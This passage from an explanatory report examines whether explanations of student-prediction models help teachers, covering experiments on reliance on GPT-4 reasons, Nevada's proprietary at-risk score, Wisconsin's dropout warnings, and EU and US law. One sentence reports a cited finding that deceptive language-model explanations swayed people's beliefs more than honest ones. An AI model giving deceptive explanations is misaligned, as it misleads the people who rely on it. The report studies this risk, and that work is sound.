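Written reasons made people follow GPT-4 more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Across all participants, both effects were statistically significant, but the change in overall accuracy was not. People without tutor training followed GPT-4 even more. With highlighting and reasons, they were wrong in 84% of the cases where it was wrong. Neither group matched GPT-4's own accuracy of 80%.

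Whether reasons help overall depends on how often the system is right. Compared with showing GPT-4's verdict alone, adding reasons cut the tutors' errors by 5 percentage points when GPT-4 was right and raised them by 9 points when it was wrong. If those figures held at other levels of accuracy, reasons would reduce errors overall only for a system that is right more than about 64% of the time. Persuasive reasons could therefore be harmful with networks like Khan Academy's, which failed to predict about half of students' wrong answers.

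Reasons also take time to read. The tutors spent about 6 seconds on a case with only the verdict and 10 seconds with written reasons. At these rates, a teacher checking 300 predictions would need 52 minutes with reasons instead of 29 without them.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern with 320 members of the public. Half judged whether students would pass a course, and half judged people's incomes. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations didn't significantly change participants' accuracy, but people followed the prediction more often with the neutral explanation than with none. An exploratory analysis suggested that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

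Neither experiment tested whether the explanations were faithful, so the results show that reasons can make a wrong answer more convincing but don't show whether unfaithful reasons are worse than faithful ones. Some evidence on that comes from outside education, in an experiment by Danry and others cited by Marusich and colleagues. Deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

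Whether a teacher catches a mistake could depend on how faithful the explanation is. Suppose Ana's brother did Tuesday's exercises on her account. A teacher who knew she was ill that day could spot the mistake if the explanation listed those exercises, but not if it listed others.

Explanations sometimes expose errors. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of people assessing claims, some participants found the system's mistakes by comparing its explanations with the evidence. A teacher can do the same only if the dashboard gives access to the student's answers.

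Another possible remedy is to give reasons why the system might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies, also outside education, in which such reasons reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Ana's dashboard might add, "This estimate depends mostly on four answers from one day."

### Attribution and advice

Many researchers argue that teachers need explanations they can act on. *Beyond Scores* includes interviews with seven practising teachers. All seven wanted to know the reasons behind an AI system's results, and six would challenge a result that conflicted with their own judgement. One said, "show me the evidence and how it arrived at that conclusion". Padi and colleagues start from a similar concern, that teachers can't target their help without knowing why a model predicts that a student will fail.

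But a teacher can't tell from an attribution what would help the student, because it only shows what the model used. If low recent accuracy lowered Ana's prediction, she may have missed the lesson on slopes, struggled to read the questions or been tired. The attribution would be the same in all three cases, but she would need teaching in the first, simpler wording in the second and a break in the third. Padi and colleagues caution that although their features come before the predicted answer in time, this doesn't establish that the features affect learning.

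The teachers in Swamy and colleagues' study had trouble with this distinction. A chart could show that the time students spent on videos mattered to the prediction, but not that spending more time would help them pass. Even so, 18 of the 21 teachers suggested at least one improvement to a course, such as shortening videos or spreading problems more evenly. Swamy and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations are useful for course design. But experienced teachers could probably have made some of these suggestions without charts, and nobody tested whether the changes would help students.

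In Conati and colleagues' tutoring system, the hint is advice, and a separate explanation gives the student the reason for it. In an earlier experiment with two groups of 19 students, those who received hints learned more, so there was evidence for the advice before the system explained it. An attribution has no such evidence behind it, but a teacher can still use it to decide what to check. For example, Ana's teacher could ask her to work through one of the missed slope exercises aloud before deciding what she needs.

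### An experiment with planted errors

Studies have not yet shown whether explanations help teachers catch a knowledge tracing model's mistakes. An experiment could test this directly by giving teachers mastery estimates, some of them wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they reject.

The records should come from students who also took a written test. Each teacher might judge 20 estimates, 14 that agree with the test and six that don't. Some of the six could be the model's own mistakes, and the researchers could create the others by mixing another student's answers into the record, as happened with Ana's brother. Teachers shouldn't know how many errors there are.

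The researchers would randomly give each teacher one of three dashboards:

- the estimate alone;
- the estimate with an explanation that has passed a deletion test for that student;
- the estimate with an equally clear explanation that has failed one.

All the teachers should be able to open the student's answers and should record their own judgement before and after seeing the estimate. This would distinguish teachers misled by the dashboard from those who were already wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) used this kind of comparison outside education. Among participants with experience of AI who saw text explanations, 37% gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong, while 51% corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right.

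The score should count both the wrong estimates that teachers catch and the correct ones they reject, because a teacher who rejects every estimate would catch all six errors. If explanations help, teachers will catch more errors without rejecting more correct estimates. If teachers do equally well with faithful and unfaithful explanations, they are probably not using the information in the explanations.

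Such an experiment would need more teachers than the existing ones, such as Khalid and colleagues' study, which had 12 in total. If teachers catch 40% of errors without explanations and 50% with them, researchers would need about 65 teachers per dashboard to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if some teachers are much better at catching errors than others.

Catching a wrong prediction also doesn't guarantee that a student learns more, since the teacher still has to choose a better response. To measure the effect on learning, researchers would have to assign the dashboards to whole classes at random for a term and give every student the same written test at the end.

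## Accountability when a prediction affects a student's schooling

A teacher who doubts a tutoring system's choice of exercise can set another one. The effects of other predictions are harder to undo, and teachers never see some of the predictions that affect their students. The table ranks four uses by how much a wrong prediction can harm a student, and separates what researchers have documented for deep knowledge tracing from what is known only for other models.

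| Use | What a wrong prediction can cost | Deep knowledge tracing | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next exercise | A few minutes on an unsuitable exercise | Piech and colleagues tried it in simulation | BKT does this in working tutors |
| Holding a student back from new material | Weeks of needless practice, or a gap in what she knows | Meng and colleagues tested cutoffs on past records | BKT does this in working tutors |
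| Flagging a student as likely to fail | An undeserved stigma, or help that never comes | No established case | Decision trees in Wisconsin |
| Allocating money or places | A lost teaching post, or a lost place | No established case | A vendor's score in Nevada |

The best-documented high-stakes cases therefore involve other kinds of model. They are still relevant to knowledge tracing, because a school that used DKT to flag students or allocate money would face the same decisions about cutoffs, records and appeals.

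### Nevada's score for at-risk students

Nevada used to count a student as at risk if she qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches. In 2023 the legislature changed the definition to the fifth of students who most need help to graduate. To find them, the state uses a "grad score" from Infinite Campus, the company whose software holds its student records. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as the output of a machine learning algorithm that uses about 70 facts about a student and compares her with earlier cohorts. The algorithm is proprietary, and a school can't tell from the term "machine learning" whether it is a regression, a set of trees or a neural network. It isn't a knowledge tracing model. The inputs listed in Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* include grade averages, absences,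 changes of address and immigrant status.

The change cut the number of students counted as at-risk by about three-quarters. The Nevada Department of Education's *At-Risk Student Definition History* lists 247,286 students at $243 each for the 2022 financial year, under the lunch measure, and 63,325 at $3,137 each for 2024, under the score. Total at-risk funding more than tripled, from about $60 million to $199 million.

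The state had set the cutoff at the lowest 20% of scores, and a score above it didn't mean that a student no longer needed help. With the same model, a cutoff of 40% would have flagged about twice as many students. Educate Nevada Now (2024), an advocacy group, complained to the state that the formula worked backwards from the number of students the education department wanted to serve.

Districts knew the broad groups of inputs (academic results, attendance, behaviour and stability) but not how much each one counted. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist*, some principals told evaluators they didn't know what the factors were, so they may not have been recording the data the score was based on. Without the weights, school leaders also struggled to work out what help a flagged student should get.

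The group of flagged students changed a great deal between 2022/23 and 2023/24. The total fell by less than 4%, from 63,047 to 60,793, but Tanner and colleagues found that 29,408 students left and 27,154 joined. Some left the public schools or moved into another funding category. Of the 50,623 who did neither, about a third lost the designation because their score was no longer in the lowest fifth.

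Washoe County, which includes Reno, saw its count of at-risk students fall by 1,833, or 36%. At the 2025 rate of $3,294 per student, that is about $6 million a year in funding. Under direct certification, a poverty measure based on families' enrolment in assistance programmes, the count would have fallen by only 7%.

Some of these students may have improved, but because the cutoff depends on rank, others may have stayed the same while students elsewhere did worse. A score can change daily (Education Week, 2024), but only the score around 1 October counts for funding.

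There is some evidence that the score identifies struggling students. On the state mathematics test, 70% of flagged students were at the lowest of four levels, compared with 32% of the others. Test results are weaker evidence than graduation outcomes would be, because the score is supposed to predict which students will fail to graduate. Tanner and colleagues argue that the score targets money more precisely than poverty measures do, but they state that they are assuming the algorithm is accurate.

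In 2025 the legislature ordered a review of the method. That November, members of the state's school funding commission raised legal and ethical concerns about a proprietary algorithm's use of gender as a factor, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025). They also asked for ways to smooth the yearly swings, and for work on a stable index that would match the score's accuracy with fewer variables. In April 2026 the working group was still waiting for data, expected in June or July, on the effects of the current funding (Nevada Department of Education, *Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

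An explanation of each score would have helped schools find mistakes. If a student's score depended heavily on her attendance and the school had entered it wrongly, someone could have corrected the record before October. Infinite Campus could also have shown whether its model uses gender without publishing the model's weights. The model flagged 24% of boys and 17% of girls, but this doesn't show that it uses gender, because boys may have more absences or incidents on record. The company could change only the gender entry in a sample of records, rerun the model and report how much the scores moved.

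Explaining a score could not have settled how many students the state should fund, or whether to fund them for poverty or for their risk of not graduating. It also would not have made Washoe's budget steadier. Publishing the weights might even cause a new problem, since districts would learn which entries bring in money.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes its models as ensembles of methods such as random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees. The state trained new models for each grade every year. The models used more than 40 inputs, including race, gender, family income, test scores and school characteristics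 such as size.

Schools received a score from 0 to 100 for each student and a label of low, moderate or high risk. The label depended on a threshold of 78.5 and a margin of error, which was about 3 points for most students. A student was at high risk if her score plus the margin was below 78.5, so with a 3-point margin, a score of 75 meant high risk and 76 meant moderate risk.

The dashboard also offered a partial explanation. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* describes separate risk tiers for attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. Most of these tiers came from fixed rules. For example, more than 20 days of absence counted as high risk, regardless of how much absence had affected the prediction. A counsellor could easily have mistaken the tiers for the reasons behind the score. They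 also left out the student's demographics and school, although the score used both, so a student could have had a high-risk label with nothing in the four tiers to account for it.

The state also explained the scores incorrectly. According to the same page, a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students had graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores ranked students reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.80, but consistently understated their chances of graduating on time. The on-time graduation rate was about 80% both for White students with scores of about 35 and for non-White students with scores of about 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached these White students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out.

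This seems to conflict with an internal state analysis that Todd Feathers reported on for the news site The Markup in April 2023. The analysis found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. But there are two ways to count false alarms, and they can favour different groups, as in this invented example.

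| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Students who graduate on time | 700 | 940 |
| Students flagged | 500 | 50 |
| Flagged students who graduate on time | 300 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 60% | 80% |
| Share of graduates who were flagged | 43% | 4% |

Flags are more often wrong in Group B, but students who will graduate are about ten times as likely to be flagged in Group A. Given the results of Perdomo and colleagues, the state's figures probably reflect the second measure, which also matters more for stigma. Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate quoted in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), said the flags make students of colour feel separated.

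Perdomo and colleagues then tested whether the labels improved graduation by comparing students whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff, who were nearly alike except for the label. Being labelled high risk instead of moderate raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Being labelled moderate instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may therefore have helped a good deal or not at all. The first comparison used only 1,888 students close to the cutoff, and the effect on students at much greater risk could be different.

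One possible reason for such a small effect is that labelling a student doesn't in itself provide any help. The department recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act and didn't systematically collect data on what they did. Results elsewhere are only slightly better. In a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools, described by Perdomo and colleagues, chronic absence fell a little after a year, but suspensions and low grade averages did not.

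Five schools accounted for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts, and within a school, race, gender and test scores were only weakly related to graduation. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have directed help just as well without individual scores, using only information about schools and districts. They attribute this to segregation between districts and warn against assuming that it holds in a place like New York City.

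Some students didn't know the scores existed. Two students who wrote *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (The Markup, 2023) found out in their third year of high school, too late to question a label from middle school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) withdrew the data on 12 October 2023 and told districts it was pausing the system to explore tools that would better meet the needs of schools and students.

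A faithful explanation would have shown how much race and school contributed to a student's score, which would have mattered legally. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, reports civil rights lawyers' argument that a government may use race in this way only if the use is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropout is such an interest, but using race is hard to justify if the labels don't prevent dropout, and only a study of outcomes could show whether they did.

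Removing race from the inputs might not have changed the scores much, because in a segregated state the school a student attends carries much of the same information. A state can do something about a score explained by the student's school, but a 13-year-old can do little about it.

### What European law requires

The high-risk category in the EU's AI Act covers systems that decide admissions, assess what level of education someone should receive, or evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". The last phrase closely describes an adaptive tutor, so even choosing the next exercise may count as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that pose little risk, but never those that profile people, and a running estimate of what a student knows is probably a profile.

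Developers of high-risk systems must make the output clear enough for a school to interpret and use properly, and must supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. The staff who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against over-reliance and override it. Schools must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and tell students that the system helps make decisions about them.

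Article 86 also gives the student a right to an explanation if a school bases a decision on such a system and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the school must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay for high-risk uses, including the evaluation of school exams (Euronews, 2025). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for high-risk uses such as education now start on 2 December 2027. The delay is meant to allow the necessary standards and support to be put in place first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

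It is less clear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. The postponement described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so on its face the right could have started in August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed. A school could reasonably argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

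The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, the student can usually demand human review and contest the result, and she is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". One unnecessary exercise on slopes is unlikely to be a significant enough effect, but a term in a lower set might be. The restriction would then apply if no teacher really made the decision.

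The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

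The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Under such a rule, a vendor like Infinite Campus could not refuse an explanation just by calling its algorithm proprietary.

A school may still have these duties even if a teacher clicks "approve". In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a mastery estimate that teachers almost always follow, although the court has not ruled on one.

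### State laws and procurement in the United States

Families in the United States have no general right to an explanation of a school's algorithm. A federal law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, lets parents inspect their child's records and ask for corrections. If the school refuses to make a correction, they can have a hearing. Ana's parents could use this law to remove from her record the exercises that her brother did on her account. It would help them less if the record were right but the model had misjudged it, because the law is meant for inaccurate or misleading entries and doesn't give families a general way to challenge a school's judgement.

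Some states have gone further. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, covered decisions about access to education. After an adverse decision, it required a statement of the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where feasible. Legislators have since revised the law, first moving its start to 30 June 2026, so schools and vendors will need the current text.

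California's privacy rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover admissions, credentials, suspensions and expulsions when a business uses technology in place of human judgement. They don't cover public schools, and they also seem to exclude a tutoring program's decision to keep a student on fractions for another week.

Where the law requires little, a school can still set conditions when it buys software. In June 2026 J.B. Branch, writing for the Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), proposed six steps:

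- statewide conditions for buying AI systems;
- impact assessments for high-risk systems;
- a ban or strict limits on predictive policing in schools;
- continued monitoring and a procedure for incidents;
- state programmes that give districts technical help and hold vendors to account;
- training for superintendents and other senior staff.

These proposals bind nobody, but Branch argues that states and the federal education department already have the authority to act on them. The fifth step is meant to help the many districts that can't evaluate a vendor's claims or negotiate a good contract. A single district has little influence over a large software company, but Nevada was buying for the whole state and could have required access to the model's weights, or at least the right to test the model, in its contract.

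### What the methods can supply

The table matches these demands with the methods that come closest to meeting them.

| What the rules or proposals ask for | Closest method | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Output that staff can interpret (AI Act) | Mastery estimates and named parameters | An estimate of 0.95 means different things in different models |
| The main elements of a decision (AI Act) | Attributions for one student | Tests of explanations for individual students, instead of averages |
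| How other data would have changed the result (Court of Justice) | Counterfactual explanations | The method of Kim and colleagues had to change about 50 answers on average |
| A chance to correct the record (US federal law) | A list of the answers that mattered | Evidence that the list is faithful |
| An assessment before purchase (Federation of American Scientists) | Post-tests and audits by student group | Written test results, which few data sets include |

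None of these legal texts mentions deletion tests or remove-and-retrain, but the ruling in C-203/22 comes close to requiring faithfulness because it entitles the student to an explanation of the procedure actually applied. If a language model writes a plausible reason for DKT's prediction without access to DKT's workings, it describes some other procedure. The same objection applies to Wisconsin's four tiers.

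The laws also ask for something that explanation methods leave out. An attribution covers the model's prediction, whereas Article 86 covers the school's decision, which includes the cutoff and whatever the teacher did. Suppose a school requires 0.80 and Ana has 0.78. A useful explanation might read:

"The system estimated your chance of solving a slopes exercise at 0.78, and we ask for 0.80. Two wrong answers on 3 March lowered the estimate. If both had been right, the estimate would have been 0.84. Mr Hall looked at your written work on 10 March and agreed that you should keep practising."

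A developer could produce the first three sentences by looking up the cutoff and running the network twice. That is much easier than dividing the prediction fairly among 200 answers. The explanation also lets Ana object that she didn't do the exercises on 3 March, that the cutoff is too strict, or that Mr Hall looked at someone else's work.

### Whether high-stakes uses need readable models

Some researchers think that schools shouldn't have to rely on explanations of opaque models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that a post-hoc explanation can't match the model completely, because if it did, nobody would need the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person affected can't tell which.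 Rudin also disputes that opaque models are usually more accurate than interpretable ones when the data consist of meaningful features. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well.

The evidence from education mostly supports her on accuracy. A regression did at least as well as the neural networks both in Padi and colleagues' tests and in Baker and colleagues' comparison with a post-test. In Wisconsin, facts about schools seem to have been enough to make accurate predictions. Nevada's commission took a similar view when it asked for an index with fewer variables. If such an index performed as well as the current score, the state would have little reason to keep the score.

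The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that requiring an explanation can deprive patients of a more accurate and better-tested system. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it worked. By the same reasoning, a well-tested network may serve students better than a readable model that makes more mistakes, provided that students can appeal. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) adds that machine learning can find patterns that school leaders have missed, and that small districts can pool data to improve predictions.

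The choice between an opaque model and a readable one depends on how many mistakes each makes and how many of them people catch. Suppose an opaque model wrongly holds back 100 students and appeals correct 40% of those decisions, leaving 60 students wrongly held back. A readable model makes 130 such mistakes, but families can see the grounds for them and get 60% corrected, which leaves 52. If they got only 50% corrected, 65 students would still be held back, and the opaque model would be better. Researchers have measured the accuracy of many models, but hardly ever how many mistakes people catch, so neither side can yet show that its approach leaves fewer students worse off.

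A rule can also be readable and still be bad. In 2020, when the pandemic cancelled exams in England, the regulator Ofqual calculated A-level grades with a statistical formula that relied heavily on each school's past results. It published the method, which used no neural network. The formula lowered about 39% of the grades that teachers had proposed, and the government abandoned it within days. The formula was unfair to strong students at weak schools even though it was public, but publishing it helped critics show quickly what was wrong.

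Appeals work much better when the school can check the prediction right away. A student held back on slopes can take a ten-minute written test, and if she passes, the school can move her on without anyone explaining the network. An opaque model is therefore easier to defend for mastery decisions than its faithfulness results alone would suggest. A 13-year-old with a dropout warning has no such test, because the outcome is five years away. She can only challenge the grounds for the prediction, so she needs to know what they are. So does a district that loses money because of a score. Rudin's rule is therefore most persuasive for the bottom two rows of the first table, where the outcome comes too late to settle an appeal.

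A right of appeal also works only if someone uses it. Confident parents with free time are more likely to appeal than parents who work nights or don't speak the school's language, and a student who moves on too early has no reason to appeal. A school could partly correct for this by giving the written test to a random sample of students after each round of decisions, including students who advanced and students who never appealed.
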